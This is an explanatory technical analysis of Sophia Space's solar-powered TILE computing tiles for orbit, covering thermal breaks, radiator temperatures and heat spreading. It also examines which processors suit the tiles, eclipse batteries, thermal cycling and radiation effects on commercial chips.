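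The inventors' other option is to put insulation in the gap. This would usually be a blanket of 10 to 20 reflective layers, often with thin netting between them to limit contact. NASA warns that the blanket's performance "drops drastically if compressed," and that heat leaks around the edges, which affects small blankets most. Both warnings apply to a tile that is only a centimeter thick, has four meters of edge for every square meter of area, and may spend months rolled up before launch. The biology payload's designers plan on an effective emissivity of 0.05 for their blanket. In a tile, a blanket with that emissivity would let through about 35 watts, no better than a gap with one coated film.

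Folding causes a similar problem for an empty gap. Its two thin sheets would presumably press together in the rocket, and they would have to separate completely in orbit because heat conducts through any spot where they still touch.

The supports between the solar cells and the radiator also conduct heat. Gaalema and colleagues use sparse insulating pillars and allow for a total heat leak of 80 watts per square meter across a temperature difference of about 30 degrees. If a tile's gap leaked heat at the same rate per degree, about 145 watts would cross it and the radiator would be at 33 °C.

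They deliberately let some heat escape through the back, and accept a radiator at about 35 °C, because they want to use cheaper cells that should stay near 70 °C. A thermal break reduces electrical output by making the cells hotter, and their efficiency curves allow a rough estimate of the loss. The silicon cell loses about 0.075 percentage points of efficiency for each degree, so cells at 100 °C instead of 64 °C would lose about 2.7 points, or 37 watts per tile, a seventh of the output. A tile would therefore probably work best with a break that insulates less than it could.

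### Why the average is comfortable

Every temperature in the table is low enough for a processor, even with no break. This doesn't require clever engineering, because a flat plate in sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun doesn't get very hot if both faces are free to radiate. Putting computers inside the plate adds no energy to it, since they run only on the sunlight that falls on the tile.

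This rule also applies to better solar cells. Cells that turned 40 percent of the sunlight into electricity, well above any in Gaalema and colleagues' comparison, would supply the chips with 544 watts, and the radiator would be at about 55 °C. Sophia Space's claim about the average temperature therefore holds up.

A radiator at 9 °C sheds little heat per square meter, so a megawatt of chips at 259 watts per tile needs about 3,900 square meters of radiator. A separate radiator at 60 °C, radiating from both faces, could be less than a quarter of that size. The hotter radiator that Angeris assumes therefore needs only part of the area behind the solar panels, while a tile uses all of it.

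This is less wasteful than it sounds, since the solar array has to be large anyway. Turyshev (2026) estimates in *Orbital Data Centers* that a conventional 1-megawatt satellite would need 5,640 square meters of solar cells when new, plus 2,500 square meters of radiator. Turyshev works at JPL, as several of the inventors do, but his design has no tiles. A tile avoids the need for a separate radiator structure by putting the radiator behind the cells. However, every square meter of solar cells then needs a heat spreader behind it, and no part of the satellite can do much more computing than the sunlight falling on it can power.

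A tile's radiator runs cool, which makes its chips last longer but requires more radiator area and mass. According to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), raising the radiator's temperature saves a lot of both, but the chips leak more current, wear out sooner and have less margin for timing errors.

### Changing the inputs

The next table starts from a tile with both films coated and changes one thing at a time, except where a row says otherwise.

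| Change | Radiator |
|---|---|
| None | 9 °C |
| Solar cells supply 306 W | 19 °C |
| Solar cells supply 400 W | 35 °C |
| Solar cells lose 15 percent of their output with age | 1 °C |
| Radiator's emissivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 16 °C |
| Radiator leans toward the Earth near a solstice, fresh white paint | 22 °C |
| The same, with darkened paint | 27 °C |
| Radiator squarely faces the sunlit Earth, fresh white paint | 40 °C |
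| Radiator is unpainted aluminum, emissivity 0.1 | about 180 °C |

The first two changes match published figures. The application's Qualcomm example works out at 306 watts per square meter. DeMillo told Payload that an array of about 2,500 TILEs would be a 1-megawatt system, which is 400 watts per tile, or 29 percent of the sunlight each receives. If the product delivers that, its radiator would run about 25 degrees warmer than one based on the application's 259 watts. It would still be cool for computer hardware, and the extra warmth might be better for the batteries.

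Age affects the two faces differently. According to NASA, atomic oxygen, ultraviolet light and cosmic rays darken coatings in orbit, making them absorb more sunlight, so engineers should use end-of-life values when they calculate the hottest case. This can make a radiator less effective on an ordinary satellite, but the back of a tile gets hardly any sunlight. If the covers over the solar cells darken, the cells would generate less electricity, making the front a little hotter and the back a little colder. The surfaces inside the thermal break should change least because the rest of the tile shelters them.

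A fall in the radiator's emissivity would matter more, though a drop of 0.1 would raise the tile's temperature by only about seven degrees. The company expects to replace hardware roughly every six years, Aerospace America reported, so the coatings wouldn't have to last the 30 years it plans for a whole data center.

The radiator's coating has by far the largest effect of any input in this calculation, but the application doesn't mention one, and neither does DeMillo's phrase "an aluminum alloy radiator." The row for unpainted aluminum shows that a bare radiator would get hot enough to destroy the electronics. An engineer would surely add a finish, so that row is hardly a prediction.

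Tilt is the other input that a designer can't avoid. The Earth's axis leans by 23 degrees, and a dawn-dusk orbit at 800 kilometers is almost 9 degrees off the poles. Near one solstice the two add up to about 32 degrees. A tile that keeps its cells toward the Sun then passes over the day side for half of each orbit, with its radiator partly facing the Earth. At the worst point, the infrared from the Earth doubles to about 100 watts, and around 80 watts of reflected sunlight also reach the radiator. Fresh white paint that absorbs 14 percent of sunlight, the biology payload's value, would take in 11 watts of that sunlight, and paint that had darkened to 50 percent would take in 40. Aging paint warms the chips only in this part of the orbit, by about five degrees.

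Cooling is harder in other orbits. Sophia Space plans to sell single TILEs that customers attach to their own satellites with an arm, and many of those satellites will pass over the middle of the Earth's day side. A radiator there could directly face the sunlit Earth, which would bring it to about 40 °C, and a warm host satellite in its view would heat it further. That is still acceptable for most chips, but the first customers' tiles may well run hotter than those in a dawn-dusk data center and pass regularly through the Earth's shadow.

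### What a thermal vacuum test would have to measure

These estimates are calculations, and a laboratory could check most of them without a launch. In a thermal vacuum test, engineers put the hardware in a chamber, pump out the air and chill the walls to imitate space. ESA's *YPSat successfully completed the initial thermal vacuum test campaign* describes one such campaign, which mainly aimed to match the satellite's thermal model against measurements and verify critical parts of its thermal design. In its report on testing the IMAP probe, NASA divides thermal vacuum testing into thermal balance and thermal cycling. The balance test, which holds conditions steady until the temperatures settle, is the relevant one for these estimates.

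To test a tile, engineers would light the front with lamps that match sunlight, or warm it with heaters, and run the processors at full power. They would need thermometers on the solar cells, on both films of the thermal break, on the chips, and at many points across the radiator. They would also need to record how much light the cells absorb and how much electricity they produce once hot.

A test of the thermal break should give an unusually clear result. In a test chamber with very cold walls and no simulated Earth, the radiator should settle at about −1 °C if both films are coated and about 37 °C if both are bare. A reading well above the expected temperature would point to heat coming through the supports, a poor finish on the radiator, or both. Testing the same tile after folding and unfolding it would show whether the gap reopens properly. To check for aging, engineers could measure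 samples of the coatings before and after exposing them to ultraviolet light and atomic oxygen.

When Sophia Space announced its $10 million seed round, Payload reported that the company would build its first two TILEs and begin ground testing in 2026. A photograph published by GeekWire in the summer shows people assembling tiles in the company's lab. As of early December 2026, neither Sophia Space nor Caltech appears to have published thermal vacuum results for a TILE. Pipeline's version of the patent announcement gives no temperatures.

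Without published test data, outsiders can't tell whether the real thermal break behaves like the coated films or the bare ones. The lack of a publication doesn't mean that a tile has failed or gone untested, because startups often keep test data for investors and customers. The software trial on Kepler's satellites won't show how the thermal break behaves, and EconoTimes' *Sophia Space Begins In-Orbit Trial of Software on Kepler Satellites* (2026) notes that the company has released no performance results from that trial either.

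## Choosing chips and spreading their heat

The radiator temperatures calculated so far are averages over a square meter, and a chip can overheat even when the average is low. A processor produces its heat in a few square centimeters, and that heat has to travel sideways through a thin sheet before most of the radiator can shed it. For the heat to flow outward, the chip has to be hotter than the far edge of the sheet.

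Like Pan, COMSOL engineer Walter Frei says chips should sit close together to exchange data quickly but far apart to stay cool in space (quoted in Albright, 2026, *AI Data Centers*).

### How heat spreads through a sheet

Suppose a chip sits at the center of a round sheet that loses heat evenly from its whole surface. Five quantities matter:

- P, the chip's heat in watts
- k, the sheet's thermal conductivity in watts per meter per degree
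- t, the sheet's thickness in meters
- a, the radius of the patch that the chip touches
- b, the outer radius of the sheet

At a distance r from the center, the sheet has already shed some of the heat. The amount still moving outward is:

P × (1 − r²/b²)

It has to pass through a ring with a circumference of 2πr and a thickness of t. Dividing the heat by k and by the ring's area, 2πrt, gives the temperature lost per meter at that point. Adding up the losses from the chip's edge to the edge of the sheet gives the total drop:

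ΔT = P ÷ (2πkt) × [ln(b/a) − ½ × (1 − a²/b²)]

The drop is proportional to the chip's power but grows only with the logarithm of b/a, so a sheet ten times as wide adds just 2.3 to the bracketed term. On a tile, power and width increase together, because a chip that uses more power needs more solar cells and therefore a wider sheet.

### A small chip and a large one

The inventors suggest pyrolytic graphite for the heat spreader but give no thickness. One millimeter is a reasonable assumption for a tile one centimeter thick. MINTEQ, which manufactures the material, reports a conductivity of 1,500 watts per meter per degree along the sheet in *Pyroid Pyrolytic Graphite*. With these values, 2πkt is about 9.4 watts per degree.

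Take first the 25-watt Qualcomm processor from the patent application. It covers 51 square centimeters and has 817 square centimeters of solar cells, so a is 4.0 centimeters and b is 16.1 centimeters:

25 ÷ 9.4 × 0.92 ≈ 2.4 °C

The chip's base is less than three degrees warmer than the coldest part of its radiator, so the average temperature describes it well.

Now take a 700-watt data-center GPU, the rating of the server version of NVIDIA's H100. At 259 watts per square meter it needs 2.7 square meters of tile, a circle with a radius of 93 centimeters. With the same 51 square centimeters of contact:

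700 ÷ 9.4 × 2.64 ≈ 196 °C

The formula somewhat overstates the temperature drop, because the hot middle of the sheet would radiate much more than the cold rim. A rough correction lowers the drop to about 175 °C and puts the base of the chip at around 170 °C. Most processors slow down or shut off near 100 °C, so the GPU would fail even though the radiator would be large enough for it on average.

Newer chips are harder to cool this way. The GPU in NVIDIA's 2026 data-center system, Vera Rubin, has a reported rating of 2,300 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. For the same sheet and contact area, the formula gives almost 800 °C, so this arrangement could not cool it.

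### Thicker graphite

An engineer who still wants the larger chip can make the graphite sheet thicker. Ten millimeters of graphite would cut the H100's temperature drop to about 20 °C, but that is the whole thickness of a TILE, and the sheet would be heavy. Space Dynamics Laboratory's *PGS Thermal Solutions* gives the density of graphite sheet as 72 percent of aluminum's, or about 1.9 kilograms per square meter for each millimeter of thickness. A ten-millimeter sheet covering 2.7 square meters would therefore weigh 52 kilograms, and it would serve only one GPU.

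A tapered sheet would do better. Half of the temperature drop occurs within 11 centimeters of the chip's edge, where all the heat passes through a small ring. Thickening only that part to ten millimeters adds about 1.2 kilograms and removes nearly 90 degrees. That still leaves a drop of more than 100 degrees, so the taper would have to extend farther out. A thick spreader is also stiff, which is a problem for a spacecraft that has to fold or roll up for launch.

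Some experimental evidence supports using graphite as a heat spreader. *Composite thermal annealed pyrolytic graphite heat spreaders produced with field-assisted sintering technology* compared discs with graphite sealed inside them to plain aluminum and copper ones. The graphite discs had lower and more even surface temperatures. They were 60 millimeters across and 5 millimeters thick, so the results are weak evidence of how a thin sheet a meter wide would perform.

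### Heat pipes

A heat pipe carries heat much farther than a solid sheet can for the same temperature drop. Liquid inside the pipe boils at the hot end, which slightly raises the pressure there and pushes vapor toward the cold end. The vapor condenses, and a porous lining called a wick draws the liquid back the way a paper towel soaks up water. In spacecraft, the liquid is often ammonia.

Ammonia absorbs about 1.2 million joules per kilogram when it boils, so only about 0.6 grams must evaporate each second to carry 700 watts. Boiling and condensing happen at almost the same pressure, and therefore at almost the same temperature, so the two ends of the pipe typically differ by only a few degrees.

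Heat pipes circulate their fluid using the chip's heat rather than a machine, so a tile with heat pipes still counts as passively cooled, even by the University of Hawaii's stricter definition.

The pipes spread heat from a hot spot along their length, so the sheet only has to carry it a short distance. With pipes 20 centimeters apart, heat would cross at most 10 centimeters of sheet. At 259 watts per square meter, the temperature would drop only about 5 °C over that distance, even in ordinary aluminum one millimeter thick.

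ACT, a company that makes heat pipes, describes a satellite radiator of this sort. Thin aluminum spread heat too poorly over long distances, and thicker aluminum would have weighed too much, so ACT's engineers used ammonia heat pipes. The pipes, together with a material that stores heat by melting, cut the radiator area by about a factor of ten. ACT has a commercial interest in promoting heat pipes, but the technology is old and has flown on many satellites.

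If a chip boils the liquid in a heat pipe faster than the wick can return it, the hot end dries out and its temperature rises sharply. The fluid also must not freeze, so water, the usual choice in laptops, would be a poor choice for a radiator that sits a few degrees above freezing in sunlight and gets colder in shadow. Most heat pipes are rigid, so a designer would have to put them between the folds or use flexible sections.

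### Smaller chips, or slower ones

The easiest way to avoid the problem is to split the computing among many processors. Twenty-eight Qualcomm processors produce the same 700 watts as one H100, and the temperature drop from each through the same thickness of graphite would be 2.4 °C. The tile's main advantage is that spreading the chips out removes most of the need for heavy graphite or heat pipes.

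Another option is to run a large chip below full power. A slower chip can also use a lower voltage, so its power consumption falls faster than its speed. Many chips give the buyer some choice of power level. A brochure from the server maker Supermicro lists NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 with an adjustable range of 400 to 600 watts, and a smaller card, the RTX PRO 4500, at 165 watts. It describes both cards as passively cooled, which in a server means they rely on the server's fans instead of their own. With one 165-watt chip in the middle of a one-meter tile, the temperature would drop by a little under 40 °C through a millimeter of graphite, and the chip's base would be at an acceptable temperature in the low 40s.

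An H100 would run short of electricity before it ran short of cooling. The tiles don't share power, and at the application's 80 percent conversion efficiency, a 259-watt tile can give its processors about 207 watts, less than a third of the H100's rating. Running such an expensive chip on so little power makes little sense unless launch costs far outweigh chip costs.

### The processors in a TILE

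Sophia Space's actual choice is much more modest. Payload reports that each TILE can power four of NVIDIA's Jetson Orins, which are small computers for robots, cameras and other machines that can't rely on a data center. DeMillo also named the Jetson Orin when NVIDIA (2026) announced its space products in March.

The Jetson Orin name covers seven modules. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the smallest performs 34 trillion operations per second, and the largest standard one, the Jetson AGX Orin 64GB, performs up to 275 trillion on 15 to 60 watts. DeMillo's statement doesn't specify which module a TILE would carry, so the most demanding one is worth checking.

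Dividing 259 watts by four gives 65 watts per processor before any losses, or 52 watts after the application's conversion losses. If 92 percent of the power reaches the computers, as DeMillo claims, each gets 60 watts, the AGX Orin's upper limit. This may be a coincidence, but the product description is at least consistent with the patent's power figure. DeMillo's description of a 1-megawatt array implies 400 watts per TILE, which would be more than the four processors need.

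The heat also works out. An AGX Orin measures 100 by 87 millimeters, and each of the four would have a quarter of a square meter of radiator:

60 ÷ 9.4 × 1.20 ≈ 7.6 °C

With the radiator averaging 9 °C, the metal plate on the module would be at about 15 °C. The module would also work with aluminum instead of graphite, though with less margin and more weight. Space Dynamics Laboratory rates its graphite sheet at six times the conductivity of aluminum, so the temperature would drop by about 46 °C along a millimeter-thick aluminum sheet, leaving the plate at around 45 °C.

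The joints between the layers may matter as much as the spreader. DeMillo says the spreader is "pushed up against" the radiator. Two metal plates that look flat touch at only a few points, and in a vacuum there is no air to carry heat across the gaps. The poor contact hardly matters when the heat is spread over a whole square meter, because each square centimeter passes so little. Under the processor, the heat flow per unit area is about 27 times as high. If that joint passed 1,000 watts per square meter per degree, an assumed value, it would add 7 °C, as much as the graphite does. A soft filler reduces this temperature rise if it stays in place through launch and years of temperature changes.

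Sophia Space is also considering newer chips. Its home page, *Orbital compute and data centers*, offers a TILE with "NVIDIA Jetson + Blackwell." Blackwell is a generation of NVIDIA chips that includes both data-center GPUs and small modules, so the phrase could mean either. The best fit for the available power is the Jetson T4000, a Blackwell module that uses 40 to 70 watts. According to NVIDIA's data sheet (2026), it measures 100 by 87 millimeters, the same as the AGX Orin, and has a cooling plate with a built-in heat pipe. A TILE with four of these modules would therefore contain heat pipes whatever its spreader was made of.

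### Compared with a data-center GPU

The table compares the two Jetsons with the Rubin GPU. NVIDIA publishes the Rubin's specifications and gives the T4000's in a separate technical article. The speeds are peaks that real work seldom reaches. The Orin's speed is for 8-bit numbers, and the other two are for 4-bit numbers, which are easier to process.

| | Jetson AGX Orin | Jetson T4000 | Rubin GPU |
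|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15–60 W | 40–70 W | about 2,300 W |
| Peak operations per second | 275 trillion | 1,200 trillion | 50,000 trillion |
| Memory | 64 GB | 64 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 205 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s |
| Built-in links to other chips | about 1 GB/s | about 9 GB/s | 3,000 GB/s |

One Rubin GPU has the peak speed of about 42 T4000s but uses as much power as 33. Per watt, the T4000 reaches 17 trillion operations per second and the Rubin about 22 trillion, so a tile with current small chips loses surprisingly little computing speed per watt. The Orin is a weaker choice. At full power it performs fewer than 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, while the Qualcomm chip in the patent application is rated at 8 trillion.

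The large GPU's greater advantage is in moving data. Its memory is 70 times as fast as the T4000's, and its links are hundreds of times as fast. Sophia Space could add better optical links through the module's expansion connector, but the connector can carry only about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction.

A megawatt can therefore power very different machines. NVIDIA plans on 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center, or 400 per megawatt. DeMillo's 1-megawatt array of about 2,500 TILEs would have 10,000 Jetsons. If the Jetsons were T4000s, their combined peak performance would be 60 percent of the 400 GPUs', but a programmer would have to divide each job into many more pieces.

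### Work that suits a tile

Image processing is the obvious use because a satellite photograph divides easily into squares, and a chip can search one square for ships or smoke without data from the others. The chips therefore exchange very little data, and the result is often a short message. According to NVIDIA's *Space Computing*, analyzing data on board can cut the wait for results from hours to minutes.

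Sophia Space's customer list fits this well. DeMillo told Aerospace America about tracking ships and avoiding pirates, routing aircraft around weather, and combining radar with other images to analyze wildfire smoke. Most of these jobs involve a steady stream of small, separate problems.

NVIDIA (2026) reported in December that the Earth-imaging company Planet already uses the Jetson AGX Orin for such work on its Pelican satellites and plans to use Jetson Thor, the family that includes the T4000, on its next generation. This is good evidence that the processor can work in orbit, but not that the tile can cool it, because those satellites have conventional bodies.

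Small and medium-sized language models should also run well. In NVIDIA's own tests, a T4000 produced 40 to 218 tokens (pieces of words) per second with models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It reached 66 to 92 percent of the speed of the T5000, a larger version that can draw up to 130 watts. Those tests were on the ground, but the electronics do the same work in orbit at the same temperature unless radiation interferes.

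A larger model has to be divided among chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it would fill eight T4000s, or two tiles, before counting the memory needed to run it. Each chip can hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. This transfers only tens of kilobytes per token, which even the Orin's link can handle. But every token has to go through all eight chips in turn, and their memory is slow, so a user would wait longer for an answer. The method works best when many requests are in progress at once and none needs a quick answer.

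### Why large models need fast links

Training is a much harder case. In the usual method, each chip works through different examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then have to combine their results before any of them can start the next step.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, two bytes for each change comes to 64 gigabytes. A common way of combining the results has each chip send about twice that, or 128 gigabytes, at every step. The time this takes depends on the link:

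- Jetson AGX Orin: about 100 seconds
- Jetson T4000: about 14 seconds
- Rubin GPU: less than a tenth of a second

A training run can have 100,000 steps. At 100 seconds each, the Orins would spend nearly four months just exchanging data.

Slower chips can't make do with slower links, because dividing the same job among 42 times as many chips leaves each with less calculation to do between exchanges, while the amount it has to send stays about the same. The small chips don't have enough link capacity. Distance adds little delay, since light takes only 0.3 millionths of a second to cross 60 meters of optical fiber, the width of a server module.

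Some training methods exchange data less often, which would help. Adapting a small model to a new kind of satellite image also seems realistic, since it changes relatively few parameters. But the most advanced models have far more than 32 billion parameters. One of NVIDIA's benchmarks for Vera Rubin is training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month. For work on that scale, NVIDIA describes the unit of computing as the whole data center rather than the individual GPU server.

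The background section of *Space-Based Data Centers* compares the energy used in one ChatGPT training run to what 120 households use in a year. The inventors' tile is poorly suited to training models. It is much better suited to running models already trained on the ground, and running them also takes a great deal of electricity.

NVIDIA divides its own products in a similar way. Its March announcement recommends Jetson Orin for vision, navigation and sensor data, and a much larger module with a Rubin GPU for large language models in orbit. Its Kyber Galaxy system puts 72 linked Rubin GPUs on a single satellite. The patent application allows different tiles to carry different processors, so Sophia Space could put somewhat larger chips on some of them. But no tile could run a Rubin GPU near full power as long as each is limited to its own few hundred watts.

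## Keeping a tile working through shadow, radiation and failures

The calculations so far assume steady sunlight, a steady computing load and working parts. A tile in orbit would not always have these, and nobody could visit to repair it. The evidence on how well it would keep working comes from calculations and from tests on other companies' hardware.

### Seventeen minutes of darkness

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at 800 kilometers stays in sunlight for about 290 days a year. During the other 75 days, around one of the solstices, it crosses the Earth's shadow on every orbit. This happens when the Sun is less than about 63 degrees from the plane of the orbit. At the solstice, the combined tilts of the Earth's axis and the orbit reduce that angle to 58 degrees. The longest shadow lasts about 17 minutes of a 101-minute orbit, and the satellite crosses the shadow nearly 1,100 times a year.

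In *Space-Based Data Centers*, the inventors allow for 100 watt-hours of energy storage. At 259 watts, it would last:

100 Wh ÷ 259 W ≈ 0.39 hours, or 23 minutes

That is enough for the longest shadow if the 100 watt-hours are for one tile, but the inventors don't say whether they are. They can't mean a whole server module, because it would drain the battery in under half a second. They might mean a separate support tile that also powers three compute tiles, in which case the battery would last about six minutes. But Alkalai told GeekWire that tiles share no power, so the inventors most likely mean one battery per tile. Each battery would weigh about half a kilogram if made of ordinary lithium-ion cells.

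Running the processors at full power through the longest shadow would use 73 of the 100 watt-hours. Lithium-ion batteries wear out faster the more deeply they discharge, so engineers usually plan to use well under half the capacity on each orbit. Recharging would take about 52 watts, a fifth of the tile's output, for the rest of the orbit.

It may be better to let the processors sleep during the shadows, which add up to less than 3 percent of the year, so the tile would lose very little output. By DeMillo's figures, 8 percent of a TILE's power goes to things other than computing. Running only those for 17 minutes would take about 6 watt-hours.

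Customers might mind the interruptions more than the lost output. The patent application describes a data center of 100 modules in a line about 101 kilometers long. At orbital speed the whole line would enter shadow within 14 seconds, so no sunlit module could take over the work. Image analysis can usually wait 17 minutes, but a service that has to answer at any moment would need its batteries or a second data center elsewhere on the orbit.

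Tiles that customers attach to their own satellites would face more darkness. In many orbits at the same height, a shadow can last 35 minutes and come 14 times a day all year. Running a tile at full power through each shadow would take about 150 watt-hours, more than the inventors allow.

### Heating and cooling

When the processors stop, the back of the tile continues to radiate. With both films of the thermal break coated, it emits about 280 watts more than it absorbs from the Earth. Suppose that the tile weighs 10 kilograms, nearly all of it behind the thermal break, and that each kilogram takes 900 joules to warm by one degree, as aluminum does:

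280 W ÷ (10 kg × 900 J per kg per °C) ≈ 0.03 °C per second, or about 2 °C per minute

The weight is an assumption, and a tile half as heavy would cool twice as fast. Cooling slows as the temperature falls, so the longest shadow would cool a sleeping tile's radiator from 9 °C to about −15 °C.

The solar cells would change temperature far more, because they are thin and the thermal break insulates them from the warmer electronics. If the cells and their film weigh 1 kilogram per square meter, they would cool from 100 °C to around −75 °C in the shadow and heat up again within minutes of leaving it.

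Repeated temperature swings like these crack solder because a circuit board expands about five times as much as silicon for each degree of warming, which strains the joints between them. As a rule of thumb, the number of cycles a joint survives falls with the square of the temperature swing. Electronics makers commonly test parts for 1,000 cycles between −40 and 125 °C. By that rule, a part that passes should survive more than 40,000 swings of 25 degrees. Shadows in a dawn-dusk orbit would cause about 6,400 in six years, so the solder behind the thermal break is probably safe.

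The layers in front are at more risk. The metal strips that connect solar cells flex in each cycle, and a coating can crack or peel off the Kapton. If the films wrinkled enough to touch, heat would leak through the thermal break. Solar arrays on most satellites in low orbit go through large temperature swings about 5,000 times a year, so manufacturers have plenty of experience with this, but less with cells on 7-micron film that unrolls in orbit.

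Charging a lithium-ion cell below freezing deposits metallic lithium inside it, which permanently reduces its capacity and can cause a short circuit, so a tile that slept through a shadow would have to warm its battery before recharging it.

*Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, lists less thermal cycling and smaller batteries among the advantages of steady sunlight. The tile would have both advantages for most of the year, but its designers still have to build it for the 75 days without steady sunlight.

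### Uneven work and SOOS

It would be natural to expect busy tiles to overheat, but a tile can't use more power than its own solar cells supply, and at full power its radiator is at only about 9 °C. The greater danger is to idle tiles. Their cells absorb the same sunlight, but any electricity the chips don't use stays in the cells as heat, on the wrong side of the thermal break. For a tile in steady sunlight with both films coated, the balance works out like this:

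| Electricity used behind the thermal break | Radiator | Solar cells |
|---|---|---|
| 259 W | 9 °C | 100 °C |
| 130 W | −22 °C | 111 °C |
| None | −74 °C | 122 °C |

An idle tile would take a few hours to get that cold, but it would need heaters long before then, because many commercial computer modules have a lower limit of around −25 °C. Keeping the whole radiator at 0 °C takes about 215 watts from the chips and heaters together, so the heating a TILE needs can be modest, as Aerospace America describes it, only while the processors are busy. An idle tile in sunlight has that much electricity to spare, so a cheap resistor would provide enough heat.

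SOOS, the company's operating system, is meant to manage the tiles without human operators. According to Aerospace America, it would track each tile's temperature and workload, schedule jobs, move work away from a failed quad or tile, and install firmware and security updates.

The tiles don't share heat, so SOOS can even out their temperatures only by moving jobs. It should spread work thinly across all the tiles. Operators on the ground often do the reverse, filling some servers so they can switch others off.

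Short jobs matter less because a whole tile's temperature changes by only about 2 °C a minute, so brief bursts of work would mostly average out. In Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma*, running a small language model raises a Jetson Orin Nano's power draw from about 4 to 11 watts and its temperature by 3 to 5 °C.

*ASTREA* (2025) describes AI software for temperature control that ran on the International Space Station but responded too slowly for the rapid heating and cooling of low orbit. It would be safer to give each tile a simple thermostat for emergencies and leave the planning to SOOS.

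A bad automatic update could stop every tile at once, even if the tiles have separate power. The usual precaution is to update a few machines first and keep the old version on board. The November 2026 trial on Kepler's satellites is at least a chance to practice this.

### Radiation and thin shielding

Radiation damages chips gradually and causes sudden errors. The gradual damage comes from charge that builds up in a chip's insulating layers until its transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram.

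Sudden errors come from single particles. A particle passing through a chip leaves a trail of charge, which can flip a bit or freeze the chip until it restarts. The charge can also set off a latch-up, an internal short circuit that may destroy the chip unless something cuts the power quickly.

Gerster and Dickhut (2026) report in *Experiment Development and Verification for the Demonstration of Advanced Radiation Shielding* that most of the radiation dose in sun-synchronous orbits at 500 to 600 kilometers comes from protons and electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. The number of protons rises by several orders of magnitude over the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the field is weak. The inventors call radiation at 800 kilometers low. It is low compared with much higher orbits, but a tile there would be closer to the main radiation belts than a satellite at 550 kilometers and would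 receive more radiation.

Radiation-hardened chips exist, but they cost more, perform worse and are generations behind. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. That leaves commercial chips behind some shielding, and a tile doesn't have much. If it weighs 10 kilograms per square meter, all its layers together are equivalent to this thickness of aluminum:

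10 kg/m² ÷ 2,700 kg/m³ ≈ 3.7 mm

A chip in the middle has only part of that on each side. The main weakness of thin shielding is that it lets electrons through. In a table in *The JEM-EUSO Mission* (2013), electrons account for 98 percent of the dose behind 0.8 millimeters of shielding in the space station's orbit. In the simulations in *YBCO-based non-volatile ReRAM tested in Low Earth Orbit* (2020), electrons outnumbered protons by about 100 to 1 at energies below 10 million electronvolts (MeV), but the two contributed similar shares of the dose behind 9 millimeters of aluminum.

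The first few millimeters of extra shielding would therefore help most, and only the sensitive parts need them. Putting the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum above and below four Jetson modules would add about 2 kilograms per tile, plus some for the edges. That much aluminum wouldn't fit inside a tile one centimeter thick, but 1.6 millimeters of tantalum, a much denser metal, weighs the same per square meter. Gerster and Dickhut calculate that their layered carbon-fiber composite would let through 30 percent less dose than aluminum, and they have designed an experiment to check this in orbit.

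### Google's beam tests

The best public evidence on how radiation affects modern AI chips comes from Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for groups of satellites carrying its AI processors, called TPUs. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of exposing a Trillium TPU and its host server to a beam of 67 MeV protons at the University of California, Davis.

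The beam was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and its memory. It entered from below because the main heat sink, which the chip needed to run at full power, sat on top. The team ran tests that stressed the memory, others that stressed the calculating circuits, and a complete transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

They estimated that a chip behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The table gives the dose at which each problem appeared and, for repeated faults, the implied rate at 150 rad a year.

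| Problem | Dose | Rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory begins to behave irregularly | 2,000 rad | after about 13 years |
| Permanent failure from accumulated dose | none by 15,000 rad | – |
| Wrong result with no warning | one per 17 rad | about 9 a year |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | one per 44 rad | about 3 a year |
| Host server crash blamed on its processor | one per 450 rad | one every 3 years |
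| Host server crash blamed on its memory | one per 400 rad | one every 2.7 years |

Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, calls the chips "surprisingly radiation-hard," which seems right for accumulated dose. However, the 15,000 rad result comes from a single chip, and the beam delivered up to 1,000 rad a minute, whereas 15,000 rad would take a century to accumulate in orbit. Gerster and Dickhut note that ground beams reproduce only a narrow part of the mix of particles in orbit and can't imitate slow aging.

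A tile has less margin than Google's design. To stay below 2,000 rad until it is replaced after six years, its memory could receive at most about 330 rad a year. That is little more than twice the yearly dose Google estimates behind much thicker shielding. The 2,000 rad threshold is for the stacked memory in a TPU. Jetsons use a different kind, so Sophia Space would have to test its own modules.

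Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that nine silent errors a year on one chip would make about one result in 3 million wrong if the chip runs the model once a second. They consider that rate probably acceptable for running a trained model and leave the effect on training to further study. DeMillo's 1-megawatt array would have 10,000 Jetsons. If each were as sensitive as a TPU, the array would produce about ten silent errors an hour. A Jetson is smaller and may have fewer errors, but thinner shielding would increase the number.

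### Other commercial parts

Tests of other hardware support the case for checking whole boards. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial chip running a small image-recognition network. They used a 2-centimeter proton beam centered on the chip and a 4-centimeter beam that also covered its memory and nearby circuits. All nine faults began under the wider beam, so testing the processor alone might have missed them.

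Storage drives also vary in radiation tolerance. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a proton test from August 2022 in which The Aerospace Corporation attached four commercial drives to Jetson Nano computers. The two Western Digital drives froze a tenth as often as those from Swissbit and Greenliant, and one Greenliant drive failed permanently. To restore a frozen drive, the operators had to switch its Jetson off and on again. This is easier on a tile with its own power supply, because restarting it doesn't interrupt neighboring tiles.

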